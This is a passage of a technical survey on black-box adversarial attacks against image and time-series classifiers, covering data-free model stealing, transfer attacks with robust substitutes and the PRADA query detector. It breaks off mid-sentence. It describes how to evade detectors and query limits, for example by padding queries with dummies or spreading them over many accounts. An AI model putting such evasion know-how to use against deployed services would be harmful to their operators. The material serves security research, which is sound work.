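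To estimate the gradient at an image x with n pixel values, the attacker chooses m random directions u, takes a small step h along each one, and averages the results:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/m) Σ n · [L(x + hu) − L(x)] / h · u

The generator has millions of weights, and estimating a gradient for all of them would take too many queries. The attacker therefore estimates the gradient only for the image, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, and backpropagates it through the generator, whose weights are known. *MAZE* (2020), a similar method developed at about the same time, does the same.

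One random direction was enough to estimate the gradient. The estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, but it always points in a direction that increases the disagreement. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the substitute's accuracy never exceeded 20%. Using more directions gave better estimates but left fewer queries for training the substitute. With one direction, 71% of the queries went to training the substitute, which reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries. With ten directions, training used 31% of the queries, and reaching the same accuracy took 20 million.

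The targets were ResNet-34s, and the copies were smaller ResNet-18s. After 2 million queries, the copy of the house-number classifier had 95.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 96.2%. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million. These totals exclude the queries used to find good training settings, and the results may be sensitive to those settings. Truong and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10 but got only 45.6% accuracy, below its published figure.

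Truong and colleagues say the attacker needs only an architecture that suits the type of task and has enough capacity. Their experiments give limited support for this, since the target and the copy were both ResNets, and they measured the copy's accuracy, not whether adversarial examples made on it also fooled the target. According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), later methods avoid estimating the target's gradient by giving the generator a different objective, and one of them needs only the labels the target outputs. This last method is not strictly data-free, because it starts from artificial images of random shapes on coloured backgrounds.

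### Aligning the positions of the classes

Both methods train the substitute to match the target's outputs on the generated images. This may be enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack also requires the substitute to have learned in which direction to change an image to reach each class. Suppose a change to a picture of a cat makes the substitute classify it as a truck but makes the target classify it as a ship. The change succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted attack meant to produce "truck".

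Meng, Shao and colleagues, in *Inter-Class Topology Alignment for Efficient Black-Box Substitute Attacks*, train the substitute on these directions explicitly. Their method, ICTA, takes a training image x, picks a wrong class c, and moves the image towards that class according to the substitute:

x′ = x − φ · ∇ₓL(S, x, c)

Here L(S, x, c) is the substitute's loss when c counts as the correct class, and φ is a random step size. The attacker queries the target with both x and x′ and trains the substitute to match the target's output on each. If the substitute classifies x′ as a truck and the target returns "ship", training moves the substitute's output toward "ship". The total loss gives matching the target at x′ ten times the weight of matching it at x, and includes the ordinary classification loss as a third term.

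The step resembles Jacobian-based augmentation, which also queries the target with images moved along the substitute's gradient. But ICTA aims at a chosen wrong class, uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, and varies the length of the step, so its queries spread over a wider area. It also lets pixel values go outside their valid range. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would clip these values, which might weaken the method.

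In the setting that Meng and colleagues call "data-free", the images come from Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on an enormous collection of pictures. The attacker therefore lacks the target's data but has a very good source of realistic images. LCA, an earlier method from the same group, uses the same source, which makes it the fairest comparison. The table shows success rates for projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255 against targets that returned probabilities. Each method had 2 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 3 million for the other datasets.

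| Target | DaST, targeted | LCA, targeted | ICTA, targeted | LCA, untargeted | ICTA, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 18.61% | 79.98% | 91.40% | 97.30% | 99.19% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 11.41% | 51.50% | 74.49% | 96.49% | 99.25% |
| VGG-19, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 5.20% | 15.45% | 33.41% | 70.58% | 93.39% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, ICTA improved targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones. The reasoning behind ICTA predicts this difference, but untargeted attacks on these datasets also had little room to improve. On TinyImageNet, ICTA improved untargeted attacks slightly more than targeted ones.

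Some of the gain came from a better measure of the difference between the models' outputs. In a test on CIFAR-100 where the attacker had the whole training set, the new measure alone raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 46.14% to 57.67%. Adding the moved images raised it to about 79%.

Returning only labels did not protect the CIFAR-10 classifier from ICTA, whose targeted success rate was 93.10% with labels and 91.40% with probabilities. On CIFAR-100, returning only labels lowered the rate from 74.49% to 61.71%, perhaps because a single label leaves out more about the other classes when there are 100 classes.

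Targeted attacks on classifiers with many classes remained much harder than with full access to the target, even when the attacker had all the training data. On TinyImageNet, ICTA with all the training data reached between 47% and 58% of the targeted success rate that projected gradient descent achieved with the target's own gradient. Meng and colleagues attacked nine target architectures, but the main text of their paper does not name the substitute's architecture, so the results do not show how much that choice contributed.

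### What attackers in earlier tests already knew

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, examined 18 earlier attacks and found that researchers had tested nearly all of them on targets whose training data overlapped with the substitute's. The target and substitute usually shared a list of classes too. The attack by Papernot and colleagues was one of the few without overlapping training data, but it used the target's list of classes.

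To find out how much this knowledge helps, Jalwana and colleagues collected about 2 million images from Flickr and Google and trained substitutes on 2, 14 or 25 classes. The targets were three public ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes (a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2), which lacked 10 of the 25 classes. The researchers then trained a network to produce perturbations that misled several substitutes at once, and applied them to the targets without any queries. The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. In the last column, the substitutes were ImageNet classifiers trained on the same data and classes as the targets.

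| Substitutes | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | Same data and classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Jalwana and colleagues stress that shared data and classes exaggerate the threat, and the last column supports this. But the attacks kept most of their effect when the substitute shared neither with the target. With a substitute trained on 25 classes, accuracy fell 81% to 93% as much as it did with shared data and classes. A single substitute trained on only two classes did much worse, lowering the targets' accuracy by just 20.51 points.

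The attacker in these tests lacked the target's data and full class list but still had some useful knowledge. The collected photographs showed many of the same kinds of object as ImageNet, and each set of substitutes included models related to two of the three targets. The tests did not include an attacker who had guessed the wrong architecture family.

In the reverse experiment, classifiers with two classes lost less accuracy than those with 14 or 25, and Jalwana and colleagues conclude that binary classifiers are inherently more robust. Part of the difference may come from using lost accuracy as the measure, since a two-class model that guesses at random is still right about half the time and so has less accuracy to lose.

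In another version of the attack, the attacker can query the target for labels. The attacker gradually changes an image towards another class until the label switches, then trains the substitute on images from either side of the switch. With 10,000 such images per class, the attack improved by 5.1% over the version without queries. Blending pairs of photographs instead improved it by about 3.5%, with ten times as many images. The saving in queries is probably less than tenfold, because the search for each switch can take about six queries.

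### Returning less information

A provider can hide the probabilities and return only labels. Juuti and colleagues compared substitutes trained on probabilities with substitutes trained only on labels, using 50 real images per class and no synthetic queries. For MNIST, hiding the probabilities reduced untargeted transfer from 65% to 48% and targeted transfer from 20% to 16%. For traffic signs, targeted transfer fell from 35% to 25%, but untargeted transfer, which had been above 90%, fell by at most 4 points. The substitutes trained only on labels agreed with the targets' labels almost as often as the others did, so hiding the probabilities gives little protection against copying.

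The effect of label-only access on the data-free attacks varied by target. It halved DaST's untargeted success on CIFAR-10. Against the Azure classifier, DaST did better with labels alone but used ten times as many queries. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better result to the substitute overfitting when it learned from probabilities. The method of Truong and colleagues would be harder to adapt to label-only access because it relies on small changes in the probabilities.

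A service that returns more than probabilities can be easier to attack. Some services explain an answer by using the input gradient to show how strongly each pixel affected it. *MEGEX* (2021) describes a data-free attack that uses these explanations, which give the attacker information they would otherwise have to estimate with extra queries.

### Limiting queries

Query limits affect some attacks much more than others. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), data-free methods need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. At one query per second, the 60,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues used would take about 17 hours, the 2 million for ICTA on CIFAR-10 would take 23 days, and the 20 million for DaST's label-only attack on Azure would take more than seven months.

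An attacker can get around query limits by using several accounts, and may face none if the model runs on their own hardware. To reduce the number of queries needed, Truong and colleagues suggest first training a rough copy on unrelated images and using the generator only to improve it, though they did not test how many queries this would save. Query limits don't affect a transfer-only attack like the one by Jalwana and colleagues.

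### Detecting unnatural queries

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA, a detector that looks for patterns in each client's queries. For every new image, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that received the same label. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. In a Jacobian-based attack, many queries are a fixed step away from an earlier one, which produces a spike at that distance. PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the distances. The test gives a score close to 1 for a bell curve and a lower score for other shapes, and PRADA raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

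On MNIST, PRADA detected the attack by Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries and a stronger version by Juuti and colleagues after 130. Both attacks begin by querying 100 real digits, so PRADA detected them soon after the synthetic queries started. It did not flag any of the simulated honest users.

PRADA worked less well on traffic signs. With a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms, it missed the stronger attack, whose large steps happened to be similar to the distances between real photographs. A higher threshold caught the attack after 440 queries but also produced many false alarms for a simulated car that sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

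An attacker who knows about the detector can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 attack queries on MNIST would take at least 14,274 dummies for the older attack and 4,764 for the stronger one. Suitable images are hard to make, and adding random noise to real ones did not work. Using several accounts might be simpler, because PRADA tests each client separately and needs more than 100 queries to do so. An attacker could divide the 6,400 queries of a MetaMind-style attack among 64 accounts without triggering the test.

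PRADA can miss an attacker who queries with unrelated images, because the attacker does not derive them from one another. The honest users in the MNIST test included clients that sent 6,000 digits from another dataset or 6,000 images of random pixels, and PRADA correctly let them through. It would also have let through an attacker who sent the same images to train a substitute.

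## Recent image networks as substitutes: convolutional, transformer and robustly trained

An attacker can download a substitute instead of training one. Researchers have published the weights of many image networks, and recent studies, all transfer-only, have used them to compare far more architectures than the studies with query-trained substitutes did.

The effect of the substitute's architecture is easier to see in these studies because there are no queries for it to influence. Ready-trained networks for the same task have usually learned from the same labelled images, so differences between them come mainly from their design and training method. Jalwana and colleagues found that shared training data also tends to raise transfer rates. Because the networks were not trained on the target's answers, these studies cannot show how well a design learns from such answers. A network that works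 well as a downloaded substitute might do worse if an attacker had to train it on a few thousand labels.

### How adversarial training works

Some of the published networks come from adversarial training, the leading defence against adversarial examples. Instead of lowering the loss on the original training images, it lowers the loss on altered versions, which the program keeps remaking to mislead the network as it currently stands. In the formulation by Mądry and colleagues, the aim is:

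min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss most for image x. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Projected gradient descent can only approximate the inner maximum, and it is slow because ten attack steps add ten forward and backward passes to each weight update.

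Free adversarial training, a version that needs less computation, uses each batch of images several times in a row. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the program can update the network and the perturbation together. Networks trained in either way are usually called robust, and ordinary networks are called standard. Robust networks resist small perturbations better but make more mistakes on clean images.

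### Thirty-six architectures trained both ways

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether adversarial training also makes a network a better substitute model for attacking other networks. They took 36 architectures with standard weights and trained a robust version of each, using free adversarial training with perturbations of up to 2/255.

The experiment used eight substitutes and sixteen targets, because testing every pair of the 72 networks would have taken too much computation. The substitutes were standard and robust versions of four small networks: the convolutional networks DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2, and the vision transformer ViT-Tiny. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and compares each patch with all the others. The targets were standard and robust versions of eight larger networks, seven convolutional and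 one a vision transformer.

The attack was untargeted, with ε = 16/255, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. At each step, it averaged the substitute's gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and added the result to the directions from earlier steps. The table shows the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The top row shows their accuracy on clean images, averaged from the figures Awad and colleagues list for each target.

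| Substitute | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Awad and colleagues consider the 13.16% the most striking result and conclude that robust networks are especially vulnerable to one another. The clean accuracies weaken that conclusion, because robust substitutes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on robust targets (51 percentage points) as on standard ones (52). As a share of the original accuracy, however, the loss was larger on robust targets (80%) than on standard ones (66%). By either measure, standard substitutes did badly against robust targets, lowering their accuracy by only 16 points.

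The researchers trained the robust networks to withstand changes of 2/255 but attacked them with changes of 16/255. In a separate test using each target's own gradient, changes of 5/255 cut the robust targets' accuracy to between 6% and 13%. At 16/255, they probably had little resistance left to an attacker who knew a good direction of attack, which robust substitutes supplied and standard ones mostly did not.

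Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. In a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Many networks are likely to use the bird's shape, so a perturbation that disrupts it should transfer widely, while one that changes the texture may work only on networks that use the same texture. The explanation is plausible, but a few example images are weak evidence for it.

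### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Robust substitutes had an advantage both within and between the two types of network. Grouping the individual results by type gives these average accuracies for the targets:

| Substitute and target | Robust to robust | Robust to standard | Standard to robust | Standard to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 9.0% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 27.3% |
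| Convolutional to transformer | 19.3% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 23.8% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 41.1% |
| Transformer to transformer | 6.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

The bottom row is based on a single pair of architectures, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. The paper reports 11.95% for the robust version of this pair in its text but 6.90% in its full results. Attacks between robust networks were clearly stronger when the substitute and target were of the same type. Standard convolutional substitutes did much worse against the standard transformer than against other standard convolutional networks.

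The bottom row also contains an exception, in that the standard ViT-Tiny was a better substitute for the standard ViT-Base than the robust ViT-Tiny was. The same was true of the other two pairs from a single family. The standard DenseNet-121 reduced the standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for the robust version, and the figures for EfficientNet-B0 against EfficientNet-B7 were 14.4% and 22.9%. The robust substitute was better in 27 of the 32 combinations of architectures with a standard target. An attacker who knows the family of a standard target should probably use a standard network from that family. If they do not know the family, a robust substitute is likely to be better, at least with a budget this large.

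Whether the substitute's architecture or training method mattered more depended on the target. Against standard targets, architecture mattered more. Average target accuracy ranged from 22.8% with the standard EfficientNet-B0 substitute to 40.2% with the standard ViT-Tiny, a difference of 17 points, while switching from standard to robust substitutes lowered it by only 6 points. Against robust targets, switching to robust substitutes lowered accuracy by 35 points, while the four robust substitutes differed by only 13. EfficientNet-B0 was the best substitute in all four combinations of training methods, though the targets suited it, since two of the eight target architectures were from the EfficientNet line and a third, MobileNetV3, shares parts of its design.

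### A larger study with smaller budgets

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, got a different result for standard targets. They used 181 ready-made networks and nine attacks, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The robust networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. For each dataset, the robust substitute was the robust network that ranked in the middle for resistance to direct attack. The table shows the increase in the targets' error rates, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

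| Substitute | CIFAR-10, standard targets | CIFAR-10, robust targets | ImageNet, standard targets | ImageNet, robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Both studies found that robust substitutes work better against robust targets. Against standard targets, Awad and colleagues found robust substitutes somewhat better on average, but Fenaux and colleagues found standard substitutes three to four times as effective.

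Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust substitutes transfer better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong direct attack, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and picked one model at random from each. They used each of these ten models to attack all the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a substitute's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction. With only ten substitutes, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test could not distinguish a moderate relationship from none.

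### What could reconcile the two studies

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The test with ten substitutes compared defended networks of differing robustness, whereas Awad and colleagues compared robust networks with standard ones. Adversarial training could make a substitute more effective against robust targets, while making it even more robust adds nothing.

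The perturbation budget may explain much of the disagreement about standard targets. If robust networks rely on large shapes, disrupting those shapes may take larger changes than disrupting a texture. Results in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. With ε = 16/255, projected gradient descent on a robust Swin-B transformer fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average. With ε = 4/255, the same attack on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. The two tests used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

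The strength of the adversarial training may matter too. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2/255, while RobustBench evaluates its models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, cite earlier work in which a little robustness in the substitute raised transfer rates by more than 10%. Mild adversarial training might therefore produce a good general-purpose substitute, while strong adversarial training might produce one that is useful mainly against robust targets. Experiments that vary the training and attack budgets on the same set of architectures could test this.

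LGV, one of the nine attacks tested by Fenaux and colleagues, behaved differently from the rest. It continues to train the substitute at a high learning rate before using it. With the middle-ranked robust substitute, LGV raised the error rate of standard CIFAR-10 targets to 91.9%, compared with an average of 26.8% across all nine attacks. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the substitute's robustness. If so, an attacker who has only a robust network can make it more like a standard one.

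### Whether hiding a defence protects the target

Since the best substitute depends on whether the target is robust, an operator might gain by keeping that secret. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the operator runs either a standard or a robust network and the attacker chooses a standard or a robust substitute. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the target's error rates were:

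| Attacker's substitute | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Robust | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces that the network is robust, the attacker picks a robust substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. The operator can do slightly better by secretly choosing the network at random, using a standard one 21.5% of the time and a robust one otherwise. This lowers the average error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%, whichever substitute the attacker picks.

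Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness about defences can conflict with security. In their game it does, but the effect is tiny. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. It did not help on CIFAR-10, because the operator's best choice was always to use a robust network, which an attacker can work out without being told. To gain even 0.34 points, the operator would have to leave the model undefended about a fifth of the time.

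Hiding whether a target is robust protects it more against an attacker who never considers that it might be. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a standard substitute added 4.61 points to the error rate of robust targets, while the best with a robust substitute added 17.19. Most published tests of transfer attacks have used only standard substitutes, so they have made robust targets look safer than they are. The game covers only hiding whether a defence exists, but the gains from recovering ResNet18's layout suggest that hiding the architecture can protect a target much more.

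### Choosing a substitute by its sensitive pixels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose a way to choose a substitute without querying the target. They map the pixels to which a network is sensitive. A pixel gets 0 if the gradient of the loss there is smaller than 0.00001 in magnitude, and otherwise +1 or −1 to match the gradient's sign. They compare two maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

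On ImageNet, the maps of two standard networks had almost nothing in common, nor did the maps of a standard network and a robust one. The maps of robust networks resembled one another even when the architectures differed, and their sensitive pixels lay mostly on the object in the picture. These maps are more direct evidence of shared features than the ostrich photograph.

An attacker should therefore pick a substitute with few sensitive pixels. The target is more likely to respond to the same pixels if they are few and lie on the object. If the substitute responds to pixels all over the image, the attack spreads its changes over many pixels that the target ignores. The attacker can count the sensitive pixels using only the substitute.

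Most of the support for this rule comes from tests with purifiers, programs that try to remove perturbations from an image before the classifier receives it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked through three purifiers in turn, then tested the resulting images on the unprotected classifier and on eight purifiers, either the same as the one attacked or different. One of the three used a diffusion model, which removes noise from images step by step. It left few sensitive pixels, and attacks made through it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The other two were simple blurring filters that left many sensitive pixels, and attacks made through them succeeded 41.2% and 45.4% of the time.

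These figures overstate what an outsider could do, because the attacker had the exact classifier behind the purifier and lacked only the purifier. The diffusion purifier may have done well partly because five of the targets used diffusion models themselves. But similarity of method cannot explain its result against JPEG compression, where it reached 82.2%, compared with 35.8% and 39.4% for the blurring filters. The rule still needs to be tested on ordinary classifiers by ranking many substitutes by their number of sensitive pixels. The fixed threshold could also mislead, since a network with small gradients everywhere would seem to have few sensitive pixels even if they were scattered.

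### Permissive tests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that the usual test of transfer, an untargeted attack with ε = 16/255, can exaggerate how much two networks have in common. A change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse many networks, whether or not they share any weakness. They tested OPS, a strong transfer attack, with a standard ResNet-50 as the substitute and three other standard networks as targets:

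| Test | Average success on the three targets |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 16/255 | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | 14.3% |
| Targeted, ε = 16/255 | 11.7% |
| Targeted, ε = 4/255 | 0.3% |

The attack still fooled the substitute at least 95% of the time in every test, so the drop came from poor transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend the untargeted test with ε = 4/255 as the main test, using only images that every network classifies correctly before the attack.

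Awad and colleagues used the permissive test. The size of the perturbations alone does not explain their results, because perturbations of the same size from standard substitutes left robust targets with three-quarters of their accuracy. But perturbations from robust substitutes may damage the image content more, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from a weakness the networks share.

The stricter test also shows that sharing an architecture does little by itself to ensure that an attack transfers. With ε = 4/255, projected gradient descent on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Attacks between four robust networks of different designs succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. This rate is still low, partly because robust networks also resist direct attacks. The same attack fooled them between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time when it used their own gradients.

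### Combining diverse substitutes

An attacker who does not know whether the target is convolutional or a transformer, or whether it was robustly trained, can attack several kinds of substitute at once. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, used five designs that cover all four combinations. They trained each one for another 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept a copy after every epoch, which gave 200 substitutes.

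Their attack also looks for flat regions of the loss, where an adversarial example keeps working if the image changes a little more. Before each step, it finds the small extra change that would most weaken the example against the current substitute, then improves the example with that change in place. An unseen target's loss differs somewhat from the substitute's, and an example in a flat region is more likely to still work despite the difference.

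The tests were untargeted, with ε = 4/255. The table compares the method with a basic iterative attack and with SIA, an earlier attack that applies different random transformations to different parts of the image. Both comparison attacks used the five original networks. The transformer column includes networks that share the transformer's general layout, and the last column covers one robust network, WideResNet-50-2.

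| Attack | Standard convolutional targets | Standard transformer targets | One robust convolutional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| SIA | 82.9% | 49.2% | 23.1% |
| Diverse substitutes and flat regions | 80.3% | 42.6% | 34.3% |

The new method doubled or tripled the success of the basic attack on standard targets, but SIA did even better with 5 substitutes instead of 200. The new method outperformed SIA against the robust target, where SIA hardly improved on the basic attack.

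Neither SIA nor the new method removed the difference between types of target. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers was 27 points with the basic attack, 34 with SIA and 38 with the new method, although two of the five designs were transformers. The ratio between the two types, however, fell from about three to one to less than two to one.

Zheng and colleagues also derived an upper bound on an adversarial example's expected loss on unseen targets, where a high loss means that the attack fails. The bound has terms for success on the substitutes, for flatness, and for how differently the substitutes and the targets respond to adversarial examples. Better optimisation does not reduce the last term, so the choice of substitutes still matters. The attacker cannot calculate this term for a hidden target, but can hedge against it by using diverse substitutes.

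### Using skip connections

Some attacks exploit the substitute's own architecture. ResNets and transformers consist of blocks whose output is z + f(z), where z is the block's input and f is the computation inside the block. The connection that carries z past the computation is a skip connection. By the chain rule, the gradient picks up a factor of 1 + f′ at every block. Wang, Mo and colleagues shrink the second part of that factor:

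∇ₓL = ∂L/∂zₙ · (1 + γf′ₙ) · … · (1 + γf′₁) · ∂z₀/∂x

In this formula, n is the number of blocks, z₀ is the input to the first, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient. With γ = 0.6, the value used in the experiments, a path through one block's computation gets 0.6 of its usual weight, and a path through two blocks' computations gets 0.36. The attack therefore relies less on long chains of computation, which may be specific to the substitute. The change adds no computing time.

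In untargeted tests with ε = 16/255 and a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the method raised the success rate of projected gradient descent from 45.0% to 58.7% against VGG-16 and from 2.8% to 7.9% against ConViT-B, a transformer. Combined with a much stronger attack, it reached 93.5% on VGG-16 and 51.4% on ConViT-B. The difference between the two targets was about 42 points both with projected gradient descent alone and with the strongest combination.

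The order reversed when the substitute was a transformer, ViT-B. The strongest combination in the paper's main results then fooled ConViT-B 61.3% of the time and VGG-16 56.7%. Even with methods designed to improve transfer, ViT-B was therefore the better substitute for attacking ConViT-B, while ResNet-50 was much better for attacking VGG-16.

### Searching a generative model's latent space

The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) came closest to removing the difference. It uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels, using gradients that pass from the substitute back through the reconstruction. Because the reconstruction tends to produce smooth, coherent pictures, the changes are broad and gradual rather than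 a fine texture. The attack also resizes and crops the picture at random as it runs, so that the changes survive the target's preparation of the image.

With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the new attack fooled four transformers and other transformer-like networks 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method. On four other convolutional networks, the new attack averaged 90.9% and the earlier one 91.6%. The gap in success rate between the two types of target fell from 19 percentage points to 4.

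The choice among the three substitutes also mattered less than with P2FA, a strong earlier attack, and their order changed. Average success was 89.9% with ResNet-50, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. With P2FA, VGG-16 had been the worst at 67.5% and ResNet-152 the best at 90.6%, so an attacker has to consider the attack when choosing a substitute.

Much of this success may come from larger changes to the image. The nominal budget was 16/255, but the program penalises changes beyond it rather than forbidding them. The paper measures image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for images closer to the original. If every pixel had stayed within 16/255, the ratio would have been at least 24.0 decibels. The altered images averaged 22.3, so at least some exceeded the budget.

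People could usually see the changes. Shaar and colleagues showed clean and altered pictures to eight volunteers, who judged 91.5% of the clean pictures to be original but only 19.0% of those altered by the new attack. The figure was 19.2% for one earlier attack that changes pixels directly and 11.5% for P2FA. A different attack based on a diffusion model deceived the volunteers far more often, with 57.0% of its pictures judged original. However, with a ResNet-50 as the substitute, that attack fooled the transformers only 42% of the time.

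## Copying a time series classifier by distillation

The attacks on recent image networks all used gradients from a neural network already trained for the same task. The nearest-neighbour classifier, a standard classifier for time series, is not a neural network, and its labels give an attacker no gradient. A gradient-based attack on it therefore needs a substitute model that has gradients. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, made one by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another.

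### How time series differ from images

A time series classifier assigns a whole sequence of measurements, in time order, to one class. It might classify voltages from a heart monitor by type of heartbeat, or wrist movements by gesture. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a public collection that researchers often use to test such classifiers. It contains 128 datasets, each with a fixed training set and test set.

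*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same definition of an adversarial example as for images, including the budget ε. But a series often has far fewer values than an image, so the attacker has fewer values to change at the same ε. For example, each heartbeat in the archive's ECG200 dataset has only 96 measurements.

Changes to a time series are also harder to hide than changes to an image. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) compares altering a series to altering a single row of pixels, and argues that people notice a changed curve much more easily than a few changed pixels. For example, a spike stands out in an otherwise smooth heart trace.

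An attacker may also be unable to label time series data. Papernot and colleagues could draw digits on a trackpad and know what they had drawn, but Karim and colleagues point out that telling classes of time series apart may take considerable expertise. An attacker who has recordings but doesn't know their classes has only the target's outputs to use as labels.

### Dynamic time warping

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a series the label of the most similar series in its training set. Euclidean distance, the usual measure of similarity, compares measurements at the same position in each series, so two heartbeats of the same shape can seem very different if one peaks slightly later. Dynamic time warping (DTW) avoids this by allowing one measurement to match several neighbouring ones in the other series.

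For two series q and c, matching measurement qᵢ with cⱼ costs (qᵢ − cⱼ)². The matching must start with the two first measurements and end with the two last, and each move goes one step forward in one series or in both. The DTW distance is the square root of the lowest total cost. A program finds it by filling in a table, where each cell holds the lowest cost of reaching that pair:

D(i, j) = (qᵢ − cⱼ)² + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

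Suppose q is 0, 0, 3, 0 and c is 0, 2, 0, 0. Both have one peak, but the peak in c is lower and comes one step earlier. The table is:

| | c₁ = 0 | c₂ = 2 | c₃ = 0 | c₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| q₂ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| q₃ = 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| q₄ = 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives a total of 1, so the DTW distance is also 1. The best matching pairs the first two zeros of q with the first zero of c, the 3 with the 2, and the last zero of q with the last two zeros of c. Only the difference in peak height adds to this total. The Euclidean distance, which also counts the delay, is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6.

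Many users limit how far apart in time two matched measurements can be, but Karim and colleagues set no limit. Dau and colleagues report that most problems don't need a limit wider than 20% of the series' length, and that a badly chosen limit can greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy. So the target was a standard baseline, but not necessarily the best version of it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier's label changes only when a different stored series becomes the nearest, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere. An attacker can instead use the gradient of a smooth substitute, an approach that also worked against defences that hide a network's gradient.

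### Distilling labels into a small network

Karim and colleagues attacked two targets on each dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW and a fully convolutional network. The network had three convolutional layers of 128, 256 and 128 filters, followed by a layer that averages each filter's output over time.

The substitute was always LeNet-5, a small convolutional network originally designed to read handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and then three fully connected layers. The attacker sends each available series to the target once, records the answer, and trains the substitute to minimise this loss:

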